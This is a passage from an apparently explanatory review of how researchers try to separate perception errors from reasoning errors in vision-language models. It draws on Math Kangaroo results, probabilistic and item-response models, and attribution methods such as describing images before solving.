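Torres-Camps and colleagues also correlated seven models' success with the students' facility at each level, but could not reproduce the earlier patterns. Their 56 correlations range from −0.57 to 0.92 and average almost exactly zero. They conclude that models and students may solve problems in fundamentally different ways.

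The data are too limited for that. With 14 problems, a correlation has to be above about 0.53 or below about -0.53 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Four of the 56 correlations are that strong, and about three would be even if models' success were unrelated to facility. A true correlation of 0.2 could also easily produce results like these.

GPT-4o is the only model with published correlations in both studies. Its average correlation with facility is 0.14 across the American grades and 0.05 across the Catalan levels. The Catalan average has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the two results are compatible.

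When correlating success with points, Cherian and colleagues gave the easiest problems the highest value, while Torres-Camps and colleagues gave it to the hardest. A positive correlation in one study therefore means the same as a negative one in the other. GPT-4o's average correlation in the Catalan data is −0.15, so it tended to do better on problems the organisers considered easier, as it did in the upper grades of the American contest. Torres-Camps and colleagues also say the earlier study found no positive correlation between people and models, although most of its correlations with facility were positive.

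#### Ranking models among students

Torres-Camps and colleagues estimated how the models would have ranked in the contest. The contest deducts points for wrong answers, so students often leave problems blank. To compare students fairly with models that always answer, the researchers counted each blank as a fifth of a correct answer, the expected result of a random guess.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, outscored 87% of students at the youngest level and more than 99% at each of the five oldest levels. GPT-4o outscored 37% at the youngest level and between 62% and 94% at the five oldest. As in the American contest, the exams for younger students contain more figures.

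A model's rank also depends on which students it is compared with. In the American contest of the same year, GPT-4o outscored only 17% to 40% of entrants in grades 8 to 12. The two contests use different problems, and their entrants probably differ too. Few older American students enter, and those who do may be unusually good at mathematics.

#### Better results on figures at higher levels

The share of figures explains only part of the Catalan results. Most models also did better on figure problems at higher levels than at lower ones, and this trend was clearest for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On text problems, accuracy tended to fall as the level rose, as one would expect.

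After looking through the problems, Torres-Camps and colleagues suggest that the role of the figures changes with the students' age. Problems for younger students mostly test whether the solver understands the picture. In problems for older students, the text often describes much of what the figure shows, and the difficulty lies in the abstract reasoning.

Two problems from the American contest illustrate the difference. One asks third-graders to fit four jigsaw pieces together and work out the calculation printed on them, and its text gives none of the numbers. The other asks for an angle in a triangle divided into three smaller triangles, and its text lists every pair of equal sides, so a solver who can guess how the points are arranged hardly needs the drawing.

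This explanation is plausible, but Torres-Camps and colleagues give no count of how many problems can be solved from the text. Older models did not show the same improvement. In the American data, GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro were about equally accurate on problems with figures at every level, and Claude Sonnet's accuracy fell from 46% in grades 1–2 to 30% in grades 11–12. Torres-Camps and colleagues also suggest that newer models may have learned more about the kind of geometry in contests for older students. The label "has a figure" is crude because it covers both pictures that contain the whole problem and pictures that only repeat the text.

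### Failures to read a figure and failures to reason about it

The results from both contests support the idea that perception limits these models. Models do much worse with figures than with text, whereas children do at least as well with figures. The youngest children's exams are hard for models largely because those exams are mostly pictures. When choosing work for a model, it is more useful to know that the model struggles with figures than to know the grade an exam was written for.

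Models may fail problems with figures for reasons other than misreading the figures. Problems with figures tend to cover different topics from those without. In the Catalan collection, 513 of the 603 geometry problems have figures, compared with 24 of the 178 algebra problems. Topic is not the whole explanation, because models did worse with figures than without them even within geometry and within logic. But two geometry problems can need very different kinds of reasoning. One Catalan problem shows several unfolded boxes with lines drawn on them and asks which could not come from a box with a closed path around it. A model could identify every line correctly and still be unable to work out which edges meet when the box is folded.

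Several kinds of failure can occur together on one of the easiest-looking problems in the American data, from the 2020 exam for grades 1–2. A kangaroo at the bottom of some stairs goes up three steps each time a rabbit at the top goes down two, and the question is on which step they meet. The answer is 6, which fits a kangaroo starting on the ground and a rabbit starting on step 10, since both reach step 6 after two moves.

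GPT-4o, GPT-4v and Claude 3 Opus placed the kangaroo on step 1 instead, apparently a failure of perception. From there, GPT-4o correctly calculated that after two moves the kangaroo would be on step 7 and the rabbit on step 6. It found no meeting point, became incoherent and answered 7. GPT-4v and Claude made a reasoning error as well, choosing step 4 because both animals land on it, although the kangaroo gets there after one move and the rabbit after three.

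Gemini-Pro gave the right answer for a bad reason, that 6 is the smallest number divisible by both 2 and 3. The response matrix would record a success for Gemini-Pro and the same failure for the other three. *Evaluating Visual Mathematics Problems with MLLMs* (2025), another study of Kangaroo problems, reports that Pixtral and Llama, too, often used rules of thumb or chose at random when their reasoning matched none of the options.

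Figures were a large obstacle for GPT-4o, but Cherian and colleagues found that its accuracy also depended on writing out its reasoning. When they told it to answer without explaining its steps, its accuracy fell from 63% to 32% on algebra and from 50% to 18% on problems about numbers. Accuracy also fell sharply on text-only problems, where the model had no figure to misread.

### Newer models

Models now solve most Kangaroo problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the mathematics testing platform MathArena, gives results for 168 problems from the 2025 contest, each presented as a single image. GPT-5.5 solved 94.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 89.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 72.3%. The contest took place about a year before the tests, so the models may have seen some of the problems in training.

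Figures still seem to cause more trouble for these models than for people. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on AIME and HMMT, two contests for strong high-school students that people find much harder than Math Kangaroo. The researchers report that models often make mistakes on problems that require reasoning directly about the image, and suggest that they may translate pictures into words even where a person would reason visually. If so, errors of perception and reasoning are hard to separate, because a model's description may leave out a detail needed to solve the problem.

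GPT-5.5 still failed about nine problems, too few for a useful correlation with human difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 failed about 47, enough for a rough comparison. AIMS's *MathArena*, a data release from a Stanford University lab, provides models' responses to individual MathArena items. A new comparison would also need children's results on the same problems and a label for each figure showing whether the problem can be solved without it.

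## Why right-or-wrong records cannot separate perception from reasoning

If a solver has to read a figure correctly and then reason correctly from it, the chance of a right answer is the product of two probabilities:

P(correct) = v × r

Let v be the probability that the model extracts the facts it needs from the figure, and r the probability that it reasons correctly once it has them. Suppose v is 0.9 and r is 0.5 on one item, while v is 0.5 and r is 0.9 on another. The model solves each item 45% of the time, although it misreads the figure 10% of the time on the first item and 50% of the time on the second.

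Running the model more times can't separate v from r. Ten thousand runs would measure the 45% to within one percentage point, but infinitely many pairs of v and r multiply to 0.45. The success rate shows only that neither v nor r is below 0.45, since neither can exceed 1. If the model picks at random among five options whenever it misreads or misreasons, this limit drops to 0.31, because v × r needs to be only 0.31 for the model to score 45%. Adding items doesn't help either if each has its own v and r, because every new item adds one success rate and two unknowns.

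### From human ease to failed perception

Human difficulty seems to offer a way out. When a model fails a picture puzzle that nearly every child solves, it is tempting to argue as follows:

1. People see what is in the figure without effort.
2. People find the item easy.
3. The model fails the item.
4. Therefore, the model failed to see what is in the figure.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. If 95% of people solve an item without guessing, their perception and their reasoning must each succeed at least 95% of the time. Both stages are therefore easy for people, which gives no reason to blame a model's failure on one rather than the other. The argument needs a further premise, that the model can do any reasoning that people find easy. The two models reasoned badly about the kangaroo and the rabbit on the stairs, so this premise can't be assumed.

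The stated premises can also fail, because people see some things without effort only because they have learned a convention. In school geometry, matching tick marks on two sides mean that the sides are equal. A model could report the position of every tick mark and still not treat the sides as equal. A question that shows a flag and asks for the country's capital is easy for people who live there, but a model might describe every stripe correctly and not know whose flag it is.

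An item may also be easy only in the format people used. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses 480 ConceptARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. People drew their answers with an editing tool, whereas models had to write theirs as a table of numbers. OpenAI's o3, given the puzzles as images and able to run Python code, stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. A model that states the intended rule has evidently detected the pattern in the examples. Perception errors could still contribute to its wrong grid, though, because the models often misjudged the size of the grids.

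A 0 in the response matrix may not be a failure if the answer key is wrong. If most people answered an item correctly, its original key is probably right, but researchers can introduce mistakes when they copy or translate a test. A key can also leave out other valid answers, as in the Dutch word puzzles.

Models can also get a question wrong because they reason too much. Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether certain objects were present in photographs, including copies with an object erased. The model was right 84.1% of the time when it answered directly and 79.7% when it reasoned first. In one case, it inferred from a mounted police officer that a horse was present, though the horse had been erased. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) links such errors to models attending less to the image as their reasoning gets longer. It attributes 55% of errors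 on visual reasoning tests to perception and 33% to logic, but if long reasoning causes some of the misperceptions, those labels don't identify the original cause of the errors.

### From human-like errors to human-like reasoning

Inferring similar reasoning from similar errors has the same weakness. In this invented example, people never misread a figure and the model never reasons badly.

| Item | People: v | People: r | People correct | Model: v | Model: r | Model correct |
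|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 60% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 30% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 30% |

The model's success rates match people's exactly, with a correlation of 1, a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Something like this could easily happen in a real test, because figures with more parts are harder to read and often need more reasoning steps.

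Identical wrong answers are better evidence of a shared process, but they can also have different causes. A person who adds 17 and 38 but forgets to carry the 1 gets 45, and so does a model that misreads 38 as 28 and adds correctly.

People and models can also reach the same right answer using different rules. Beger and colleagues gave o3 the ConceptARC puzzles as text, with numbers in place of colours. With access to Python, it solved 75.6% of them, while people, who saw pictures, solved 73.0%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed taking the least frequent numbers, sorting them and returning the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

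The comparison with people is rough because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. A model's stated rule may also differ from the method it used, although over 90% of the grids the researchers checked fitted the rule stated with them.

### The same problem as text and as an image

A text version that states every fact in the figure removes the need to read the figure, so its success rate is r. The image version's success rate is v × r, so dividing that by the text version's success rate gives v. For the two items at the start of this section, the success rates on the text versions would be 50% and 90%, so v is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9 for one and 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5 for the other. This comparison is fairer than the one between figure and text problems in the Kangaroo contests because it uses two versions of the same problem, while the contests used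 different problems.

The calculation assumes that the model reasons equally well in both versions. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that this can be badly wrong, after testing seven models on the same questions as text and as images of the text. On GSM8K's school maths problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% from text and 30.7% from images, which would put v at only 33%. Yet it scored 94.8% when it transcribed the image first and then solved the transcription, so it could read the problems. Its answers averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images. Its errors on images therefore came mostly from failing to work the problems out, which means that the image format had lowered r.

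The ratio can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% from the text and 77.3% from images of the pages, which would make v about 1.5. Sun and colleagues also shifted accuracy by up to 47 percentage points by changing only the font or colours, and a handwriting font lowered it the most. The gap between text and image scores therefore depends partly on how researchers render the text.

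Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, use the model's own transcription to split the gap in two:

text − image = (text − transcription) + (transcription − image)

On the 500 problems of MATH-500, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.5% from text, 76.4% from its own transcriptions and 70.9% from images. It did 0.9 points better from its transcriptions than from the original text, so none of the 4.7-point gap between text and images (before rounding) comes from transcription errors. The gap between transcriptions and images was 5.5 points. Newer models show smaller gaps between text and images on these problems but larger ones on harder material. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.0% from text and 77.8% from images.

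Lau and colleagues also stress that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers to image problems came with a correct transcription. That percentage would be high even if transcription errors often led to wrong answers, because 97% of all the model's transcriptions were correct and it fails about a quarter of these problems even as text. It failed 11 of the 16 problems it transcribed wrongly (69%), compared with 133 of the other 484 (27%).

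A model that transcribes an image when asked might still read it less carefully when solving the problem. Reading printed words is also easier than reading a diagram. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) found that the image and text versions of tasks such as counting shared, on average, only 18% of the internal components that models use for them. But the components that handle the question and produce the answer could be swapped between versions with little effect on performance. This suggests that the performance gap between the versions came mainly from how the models processed the image or the list, which is closer to a failure of perception than of reasoning.

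### Varying visual load and number of steps

Another approach is to write items in which the amount there is to see and the number of reasoning steps vary independently. Suppose a model gets these success rates on four sets of puzzles.

| | One step | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 shapes | 72% | 36% |
| 20 shapes | 48% | 24% |

Increasing the number of shapes from 5 to 20 cuts the success rate by a third, whether the puzzle takes one step or three. Increasing the number of steps from one to three halves the success rate, however many shapes there are. If the extra shapes affect only v and the extra steps affect only r, the model reads the puzzle correctly a third less often with 20 shapes and reasons correctly half as often with three steps.

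This conclusion depends on the two changes not interacting, which the fourth cell can test. If they don't interact, accuracy in that cell should be 48% × 36% / 72% = 24%. A result of 12% would mean that combining the changes lowers accuracy more than their separate effects would, perhaps because every step requires another look at a crowded figure. The comparison has to use ratios. With a result of 24%, the extra shapes lower accuracy by 24 percentage points in one column and 12 in the other, which looks like an interaction even though there is none.

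*Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, a psychology paper, calls this kind of design the multiplicative-factor method. It warns that researchers who measure only a process's overall outcome usually also have to confirm how its parts combine. Confirming this takes a lot of data. With 100 independent items in each cell, the fourth cell's result could be above or below its prediction by a factor of about 1.6 by chance, and with 1,000 items by a factor of about 1.2.

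Even perfect data would give only the proportional changes in v and r, not their levels. In the example, the four success rates would be the same whether v fell from 0.9 to 0.6 and r from 0.8 to 0.4, or v fell from 0.75 to 0.5 and r from 0.96 to 0.48.

Ding and colleagues filled a similar grid by changing the models' settings instead of the items. They increased the number of visual tokens (the pieces into which a model divides an image) and let the model reason in writing. The table covers two benchmarks of mathematics problems with figures, and its predictions assume that the two changes do not interact.

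| Model and benchmark | Neither | More visual tokens | Written reasoning | Both, predicted | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MathVerse | 54.1% | 56.2% | 72.5% | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, DynaMath | 39.8% | 42.2% | 70.6% | 74.9% | 71.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MathVerse | 58.0% | 61.7% | 66.5% | 70.7% | 60.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, DynaMath | 39.6% | 42.4% | 64.8% | 69.4% | 53.4% |

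Qwen's results are close to the predictions, but InternVL did much worse with both changes than with written reasoning alone. InternVL had a shorter maximum length for its reasoning, so unfinished answers may explain some of the drop. Whatever the cause, the assumption that the two factors are independent needs to be tested.

*VisRes Bench* (2025) found that sharper images raised accuracy by 11.3 points on perceptual tasks and by 8.4 points on tasks that require combining several rules. The product rule can explain the second gain without any improvement in reasoning, because a higher v raises the success rate on any item that depends on the image.

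### Separate questions about the facts a problem needs

To find the levels of perception and reasoning, researchers need some items that depend on only one of them. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, of the DINA model, proved exactly how many. DINA is a statistical model in which each solver either has or lacks each skill, and an item requires all of the skills listed for it. Solvers who have the skills sometimes slip, and those who lack them sometimes guess correctly. With two skills, a test can determine all of these quantities only if it meets three conditions:

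- At least one item needs only perception, and at least one needs only reasoning.
- At least three items need each skill.
- After setting aside one perception-only item and one reasoning-only item, at least one remaining item needs just one of the skills.

The smallest such test has five items, such as two for perception alone, one for reasoning alone and two for both. A visual benchmark in which every item needs both skills fails the first condition. A larger sample can't fix a faulty design. Gu and Xu simulated 100,000 solvers on a test with one item for each skill alone and eight for both, and two different sets of estimates fitted the answers equally well. One set put the rate of lucky guesses on an item at 20%, and the other put it at 5%. The theorem assumes that a solver either has a skill or lacks it, which is too simple for real models, but it shows why single-skill items matter.

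For the MMEvalPro benchmark (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), annotators added two questions to each of 2,138 image-based multiple-choice questions from existing tests, one about perceiving the image and one about the knowledge required. A model gets credit for "Genuine Accuracy" only if it answers all three correctly. GPT-4o answered 65% of the original questions correctly but only 30% of the triplets, while graduate students scored 73% and 63%. Much of GPT-4o's drop comes from requiring three correct answers instead of one, since a solver who is right 65% of the time on three unrelated questions gets all three right only 27% of the time.

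If a perception question asks about something the solution requires, solvers who answer the original question correctly should nearly always get the perception question right too. On the items from MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, graduate students' accuracy on the perception questions was 81% overall and 94% when they had solved the original. GPT-4o's accuracy was 63% in both cases. The model may often have found the answer without using the image, since it scored 46% on the original questions without the image and 55% with it.

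Some of the perception questions also test things that solving the problem doesn't require. In one problem, the lines that bisect angles B and C of a triangle meet at O, angle A is 110 degrees, and the solver has to find angle BOC. The other two angles of the triangle add up to 70 degrees, so their halves add up to 35, and the answer is 180 − 35 = 145 degrees. GPT-4o got this right but failed the perception question, answering five instead of two when asked how many triangles the figure contains. Solving the problem doesn't require counting triangles, or even looking at the figure, because the text gives all the necessary information. A useful perception question would ask for a fact that the solution uses and that only the figure provides.

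Separate questions can also reveal failures that the product of v and r leaves out. Ding and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to count parts in edited pictures of familiar things, such as a pig with the wrong number of legs. When they asked it to draw a box around each part instead, it drew the right number of boxes for 28.6% of the pictures. When they replaced the picture with a sentence that stated the count, it always answered correctly. Multiplying these two rates gives an expected success rate of about 29%, but the model counted correctly only 4.2% of the time. It often gave the usual number even after boxing the parts correctly.

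*Seeing is not Enough* (2026) calls this a process failure, in which a model extracts the evidence but doesn't base its answer on it. A full account would therefore need a third probability, that of a model using the evidence it has extracted. The boxes have the same limitation as transcriptions, because a model may look more carefully when it has to draw them.

### Multimodal item response theory

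Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, try to separate the sources of success statistically. Each model answers every item in four formats: with the image and the question text, with the image only, with the text only, and with neither, which leaves just the answer options. Their method splits ability, θ, and difficulty, b, into four parts:

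θ = θ₀ + I·θ₁ + T·θ₂ + I·T·θ₃

b = b₀ − I·b₁ − T·b₂ − I·T·b₃

I is 1 if the model receives the image and 0 if not, and T is defined the same way for the text. The parts numbered 0 are a base that is always present, those numbered 1 are for the image, those numbered 2 are for the text, and those numbered 3 are the "cross-modal" parts, which count only when the model has both. Discrimination, a, is also a sum of four parts. The chance of success follows the two-parameter IRT formula, 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

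An invented model has θ₀ = 0, θ₁ = 0.5, θ₂ = 1 and θ₃ = 1.5, and an invented item has b₀ = 3, b₁ = 0, b₂ = 0.5 and b₃ = 1. For simplicity, a is 1 in every format.

| The model receives | θ | b | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options only | 0 | 3 | 5% |
| Image | 0.5 | 3 | 8% |
| Text | 1 | 2.5 | 18% |
| Image and text | 3 | 1.5 | 82% |

Without the cross-modal parts, the last figure would be 27%. b₃ measures how much an item depends on having image and text together. A higher b₃ makes the item easier once the model has both, even though Uebayashi and colleagues call b₃ a difficulty.

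These equations describe the simpler version of the method, M2IRT. The main version, M3IRT, keeps the four abilities separate and gives each its own discrimination parameter. The minus signs before the image, text and cross-modal abilities in its published formula are presumably a misprint, because they would mean that more ability lowers the chance of success.

#### What the method achieved

Uebayashi and colleagues fitted both versions to the answers of 24 vision-language models, now outdated, on 2,900 questions from MMMU, MathVista and SEED-Bench. They also added faulty questions, made by swapping images or texts between items, to test whether the method would avoid them. They used M3IRT to select a tenth of the contaminated MMMU set, and ranking the models on those questions gave much the same order as the original benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.96 with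 M2IRT and 0.77 with random selection. On MathVista, M3IRT did only slightly better than random selection, at 0.92 compared with 0.89.

The method is therefore useful for shortening a benchmark and removing bad items. There is less evidence that its four parts describe real abilities. Both versions predicted held-out answers only about as well as ordinary IRT, which uses a single ability. On SEED-Bench, 17 of the 21 published estimates of cross-modal ability are zero or the highest value the method allowed, which suggests that the data are not enough to estimate this ability precisely.

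#### Why the cross-modal part does not measure reasoning

An item can depend on both image and text without needing any reasoning. If the picture shows a red car and the question is what colour the car is, neither is enough alone, but anyone who has both can answer at once. One of the SEED-Bench items with the highest b₃ in M2IRT involves counting people in black clothes. The problem about angle BOC takes several steps of reasoning but should have a low b₃, because the text is enough.

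The base part, θ₀, doesn't capture reasoning either. Uebayashi and colleagues describe it as a base reasoning ability, but the format that isolates it contains neither the image nor the question. All estimates of θ₀ lie between 0 and 0.1.

M3IRT also adds abilities together, whereas perception and reasoning multiply when an item needs both. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) explains that strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another in a compensatory model, but not in a non-compensatory one. M3IRT does multiply I by T, but these only record what the model received, not how well it used it. On MathVista, Amazon's Nova-Lite and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B both have a total ability of 4.1, but nearly all of Nova-Lite's comes from the text part and nearly all of Qwen's from the cross-modal part.

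Uebayashi and colleagues also checked whether people need both image and text to answer the items with a high b₃. Nine crowd workers answered each of 200 questions per benchmark with the image, the text or both. The researchers compared b₃ with how much better the workers did with both than with one alone, on average. The rank correlation was 0.35 on SEED-Bench, 0.08 on MMMU and −0.16 on MathVista. The MathVista result means little, because the workers solved only 23% of those questions even with both, and did better on average with just one. On SEED-Bench, where they solved 62%, models and people needed both on the same items to some extent.

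## Experiments that change what a model sees or how it reasons

From a model's success rate, researchers can learn only the product of v, its chance of extracting the facts it needs from a picture, and r, its chance of reasoning correctly from them. They can learn more by giving the model a better description of the picture, or by passing the model's own description to a better reasoner. They can also ask the model to state the rule behind its answer, or examine its wrong answers for signs of the cause.

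### Describing each image before solving the puzzle

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, separated describing from solving in three kinds of puzzle:

- **Mini-ARC** asks the solver to find and apply a rule for changing small coloured grids, as ConceptARC does.
- **Bongard-LOGO** shows line drawings that share a concept and others that lack it, and asks which group a new drawing belongs to.
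- **ACRE** shows six scenes in which certain objects do or don't make a board light up. The solver predicts what other sets of objects will do, or answers that the scenes don't settle it.

The test has two stages. In the first, a model describes each image without seeing the others, following instructions to pick out features such as objects, colours and shapes. In the second, a model receives all the images together with the descriptions and solves the puzzle. Because the first stage never compares images, it can't find the rule that connects them. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute any improvement over giving the model only the images to better perception.

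| Puzzles | Model | Images only | Images with the model's own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

On ACRE, the researchers also gave GPT-4o's descriptions of the images to LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model (both models are now old). LLaVA-1.5 then scored 82.5%, not far below the 93.0% that GPT-4o scored from the images alone. The weaker model could evidently do most of the reasoning once it had a good description of each scene.

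Describing a scene involves deciding what matters, though. Nine red cells in a grid could be nine separate cells, three rows or one square. Calling them a square is a step towards a rule such as "move the square to the edge", and the instructions encourage it. The gain is perceptual by Wang and colleagues' definition, which includes recognising objects, but it doesn't show that the model had failed to detect the nine cells.

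The second stage also gives the model more text, and the procedure uses more computation. Writing out intermediate steps can raise accuracy a great deal even when there is no picture, as it did for GPT-4o on the Kangaroo problems. Describing one image at a time may also help a model that confuses several images shown together. The study reports no control in which the model writes equally long notes that contain no useful description.

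#### Which step failed first

The researchers also read the models' written reasoning on 50 Mini-ARC, 50 ACRE and 100 Bongard-LOGO puzzles. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong: seeing the examples, finding the rule, seeing the test image or applying the rule. Adding up the three sets gives these totals.

| Outcome on 200 puzzles | Images only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
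| Perception error | 103 | 62 |
| Reasoning error | 17 | 34 |
| Correct | 80 | 104 |

Perception accounts for 86% of the errors without descriptions and 65% with them. Wang and colleagues summarise the share as about 80%.

Attributing each failure to its earliest error inflates the share of perception errors, because perception comes first. Suppose a model reads half of the puzzles correctly and, independently, reasons correctly on half. It fails 75% of them, and two thirds of those failures count as perception errors because they begin with a misreading, although the model is equally bad at both steps.

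When given descriptions, the models made 41 fewer perception errors but solved only 24 more puzzles, while reasoning errors doubled. Many of the failures attributed to perception would therefore probably have happened anyway. The study also doesn't report how often two people reading the same reasoning would attribute a failure to the same cause.

### Recovering failures with stronger perception or stronger reasoning

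Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, avoid choosing a single cause for each failure. Their method, PARA (Perception and Reasoning Attribution), starts with the items a model gets wrong and tests which ones it can recover with two kinds of help:

1. To strengthen perception, a stronger reference model describes the image without seeing the question. The original model then answers from that description, with or without the image.
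2. To strengthen reasoning, the original model describes the image without seeing the question. The reference model then answers from that description. A success counts only if the reference model can also answer from the image itself.
3. For each kind of help, the researchers divide the number of recovered items by the number of original failures.

They used two reference models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Luna, and counted an item as recovered if either one succeeded. They tested four open models on 200 examples from each of 17 benchmarks. Each cell of the next table gives the percentage of failures recovered with stronger perception, then the percentage recovered with stronger reasoning.

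| Model | PerceptionBench | MMMU | MME | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 43 / 20 | 41 / 64 | 55 / 70 | 24 / 9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 42 / 13 | 46 / 57 | 38 / 47 | 15 / 6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38 / 19 | 51 / 52 | 55 / 53 | 22 / 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35 / 16 | 47 / 54 | 79 / 51 | 18 / 9 |

As expected, stronger perception helps more than stronger reasoning on PerceptionBench, which tests basic visual skills. Stronger reasoning helps more on MMMU's university-level questions. On MME, a broad test of visual and cognitive skills, the two Qwen models gain more from stronger reasoning, while Gemma gains more from stronger perception. Labelling a benchmark as a test of perception or reasoning can therefore be misleading. MathVista, for example, is supposed to test mathematical reasoning, yet stronger perception recovers two to three times as many failures as stronger reasoning does, though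 neither recovers most of them.

#### Why the two counts overlap

The two percentages can add up to more than 100 because some items can be recovered by either kind of help. Suppose a model fails ten items, stronger perception recovers items 1 to 6, and stronger reasoning recovers items 4 to 8. The percentages are 60 and 50, and items 4 to 6 count in both. In Yang and colleagues' results, an average of about 40% of the recoverable failures can be recovered either way.

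Failure on such an item has no single cause. If a model's v and r on an item are both 0.7, it succeeds 49% of the time, and raising either to 1 increases this to 70%. The overlap is informative, and assigning each failure to one category would hide it.

#### How the counts depend on the reference models

A better reference model can recover more failures, so the counts depend on the reference models as well as the model under test. If the reference models were excellent at describing images but reasoned barely better than the original model, most of the recoverable failures would appear perceptual. Across the 17 benchmarks, roughly 40% of failures couldn't be recovered with either kind of help alone. Better reference models, or both kinds of help at once, might recover some of those.

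A description can also include some of the reasoning needed to answer a question. In one example, the question asks for the output at which two lines on a graph meet. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 500. GPT-5.6-Luna, which hadn't seen the question, wrote a description stating that each line passes through the point (400, 600). With this description, Qwen answered 400, which is correct.

The original model can also recover items by guessing. It gets up to four more attempts at an item, because each of the two reference models supplies a description that is used with and without the image. Random guessing among four options would be right at least once in four attempts 68% of the time. The test of stronger reasoning allows only two attempts, which count only if the reference model can solve the item from the image, so guessing probably inflates the perception count more. Testing the original model with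 an uninformative description would show how many items it recovers by chance, but Yang and colleagues report no such test.

They checked whether a model's own description preserves what it sees. Models did about as well answering from their descriptions as from the images, with average losses of 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points. But these are averages over whole benchmarks, so a model could lose some items and gain others. A model that describes an image without knowing the question may also leave out the detail that matters. The reference model then fails for lack of information, and the reasoning count comes out too low.

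The counts have some predictive value. When the researchers trained Qwen models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the models improved less on benchmarks where stronger perception had corrected a larger share of failures. This suggests the perception count reflects more than chance.

### Asking for the rule behind an answer

Without access to Python, o3 solved 77.1% of Beger and colleagues' 480 ConceptARC puzzles from text and 5.6% from images, compared with 73% for people. If v is estimated by dividing the image score by the text score, o3's v would be about 7%.

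The results are different for the rules that o3 stated with its answers. The researchers sorted these into intended rules, unintended rules that still fit the examples, and wrong rules. The next table shows o3's results without Python, calculated from the published shares.

| o3's results, as a share of all puzzles | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grid, intended rule | 52.7% | 3.1% |
| Correct grid, unintended or wrong rule | 24.4% | 2.5% |
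| Wrong grid, intended rule | 1.9% | 27.3% |
| Wrong grid, any other or unclear rule | 21.0% | 67.1% |

When o3 worked from text, it gave an unintended or wrong rule for 31.6% of the grids it got right. When it worked from images, it gave the intended rule for 28.9% of the grids it got wrong. Overall, it gave the intended rule for about 55% of the puzzles as text and 30% as images. That gap is still large, but much smaller than the gap in correct grids (77% as text and 6% as images), so part of o3's trouble with images came after it had found the pattern.

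The text version also adds information that the picture lacks: the numbers that stand for colours have an order, which models sometimes used. In one puzzle, the solver has to notice which colour is out of place. Instead, o3's rule was to spread the colour with the largest number upwards, which fitted the examples only because the out-of-place colour happened to have the larger number. People who see colours can't take this shortcut. The text score therefore doesn't cleanly measure how well o3 would solve the original puzzles if it could see them perfectly.

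Models can also lose points for formatting errors that reflect neither perception nor abstract reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4's text score rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong format count as correct.

#### Whether stated rules reveal the process

A model's stated rule may not be the method it used. Beger and colleagues found that when o3 could use Python, its rules matched its grids in 98.1% of the text puzzles and 97.4% of the image puzzles, excluding unclear rules and invalid grids. A match makes it less likely that o3 made up an unrelated rule afterward. But different methods can produce the same grid, and o3 reasoned privately before writing either the rule or the grid, so a match can't establish which method it used.

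The 97.4% for images also depends on the raters' judgement. In these runs, about 94 of o3's image puzzles had an intended rule but a wrong grid. A wrong grid can't follow the right rule exactly, yet at most a dozen puzzles could have counted as mismatches. The raters must have decided that most of these grids followed the rule apart from visual errors, such as a wrong grid size or a misplaced object. That is plausible, but it assumes a perceptual cause in the cases where one would want to test for it. The raters also counted using the wrong number for a colour as a visual error, though a model could make that mistake after seeing the colour correctly.

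A rule from one run is weak evidence of how a model usually approaches a puzzle. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 puzzles presented as text, and the model's rules fell into the same category all three times on only 54% to 56% of the puzzles. The raters who categorized the rules were fairly consistent. When four of them independently classified 192 rules, pairs of raters agreed on 85% (κ = 0.70).

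### Labelling failed answers

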